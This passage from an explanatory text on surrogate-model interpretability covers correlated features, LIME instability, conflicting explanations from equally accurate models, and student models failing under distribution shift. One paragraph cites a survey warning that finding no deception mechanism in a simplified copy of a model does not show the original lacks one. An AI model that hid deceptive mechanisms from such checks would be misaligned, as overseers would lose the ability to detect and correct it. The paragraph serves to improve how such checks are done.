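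This reasoning does not apply when the student is the explanation, like the decision trees and linear models in earlier sections. If x₁ and x₂ always had the same value, one tree could split on x₁ and another on x₂, and both would copy the teacher perfectly. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that equally accurate models of the same system can give entirely conflicting explanations.

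Burger tested how much LIME's linear models depend on the data used to fit them, using 250 predictions about income. For each prediction, the reference explanation came from a model fitted to a neighborhood of whole rows from similar people. Shuffling some or all of the neighborhood's columns changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% from drawing a new sample of whole rows. With shuffling, the average error on nearby real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so checking the error on new data would not have revealed these changes.

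Repeated training cannot measure the uncertainty from a limited sample of people. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* develops confidence intervals, which existing packages lack, for conditional importance averaged over a population. Such an interval around x₂'s importance would still not show that the teacher uses x₂.

Teachers also vary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) discusses earlier work in which models with nearly identical accuracy assigned scores with opposite signs to the same feature. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites similar results for language models trained with different settings. An explanation that is right about one teacher can therefore be wrong about its replacement. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about the task should retrain the teacher several times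 and explain each version.

### When sufficient features are not the ones the teacher uses

If the teacher uses x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features always agree, then x₂ alone satisfies p(y | x_S) = p(y | x) exactly. A selector that always showed x₂ would get a perfect score from an evaluator model, and its choice would give the evaluator no extra information because it is the same for every input. Even if the features agree only 90% of the time, a student that sees only x₂ gets the teacher's class right 90% of the time and explains 64% of the variance in the teacher's output.

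One can check whether the teacher uses the selected features by changing them in real records and rerunning the teacher. Changing x₂ leaves the output the same, and changing x₁ reverses it. If the features always agree in the data, either change creates an input unlike any in the data, and the result shows how the teacher responds to that input.

Knowing which inputs affect the output still does not show how the teacher calculates it. The formula

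x₁x₂ + x₁(1 − x₂)

always equals x₁. A program that used it would look up x₂ and then cancel its effect. Its outputs would be identical to those of a program that never looked at x₂, and so would its conditional and interventional scores. No test that uses only inputs and outputs can distinguish the two programs.

This matters when people use one model to study the inner workings of another. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) proposes explaining expensive language models through cheaper ones, which is reasonable for finding which words affect the output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when such an explanation is also evidence of how the larger model works. It finds that attention patterns are highly consistent between models of different sizes but uncorrelated with the measured causal effects. Similar attention patterns are therefore not evidence that two models work the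 same way.

Training a student on a teacher's outputs doesn't ensure that it learns a similar mechanism. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compared the internal features of students and teachers with identical architectures and found low similarity even when both had started from the same weights.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, gives an example where the distinction affects safety. If researchers build a simpler copy of a model and find no mechanism for deception in it, they have shown only that they did not find one in the copy. The survey suggests testing whether mechanisms in the copy correspond to mechanisms in the original. In practice, this would mean changing the matching internal values in both and comparing the effects, which requires access to the original's internals.

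### Inputs unlike the training data

Suppose the lender expands to a region where x₁ and x₂ agree only half the time. The teacher still outputs x₁, but the correct conditional scores are now 0.50 and 0, because x₂ no longer helps predict x₁. A student trained on the old data still outputs 0.9 for x₂ = 1 and gives scores of 0.30 and 0.20, so its explanations are now wrong even though the teacher has not changed.

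Only a test on partial inputs would reveal the problem, because the student still outputs x₁ when both features are visible. Among applicants in the new region with x₂ = 1, the teacher's average output is 0.5, but the student outputs 0.9 for all of them when x₁ is withheld. Retraining the student on records from the new region would correct this.

If x₁ and x₂ had always agreed in the old data, the student might have learned to output x₂ when both were visible. It would have matched the teacher perfectly on that data but would be wrong for half the applicants in the new region. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found similar gaps in transformer models trained on code and on sequences of brackets. Versions with simplified internal representations matched the originals less well on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. Each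 version sometimes failed on new inputs that the other handled correctly.

One can look for such gaps before deployment by keeping a whole region, hospital or time period out of the student's training data, then testing the student on it. Inputs that no record covers have to be created, and random changes are a poor way to create them. When Burger added random noise to five columns of census data, about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because of negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between columns did not help. Copying whole rows from similar people produced no impossible records, but such rows cannot show what the teacher does with a new kind of applicant. To find that out, people who know the subject need to write unusual but possible cases and run the teacher on them.
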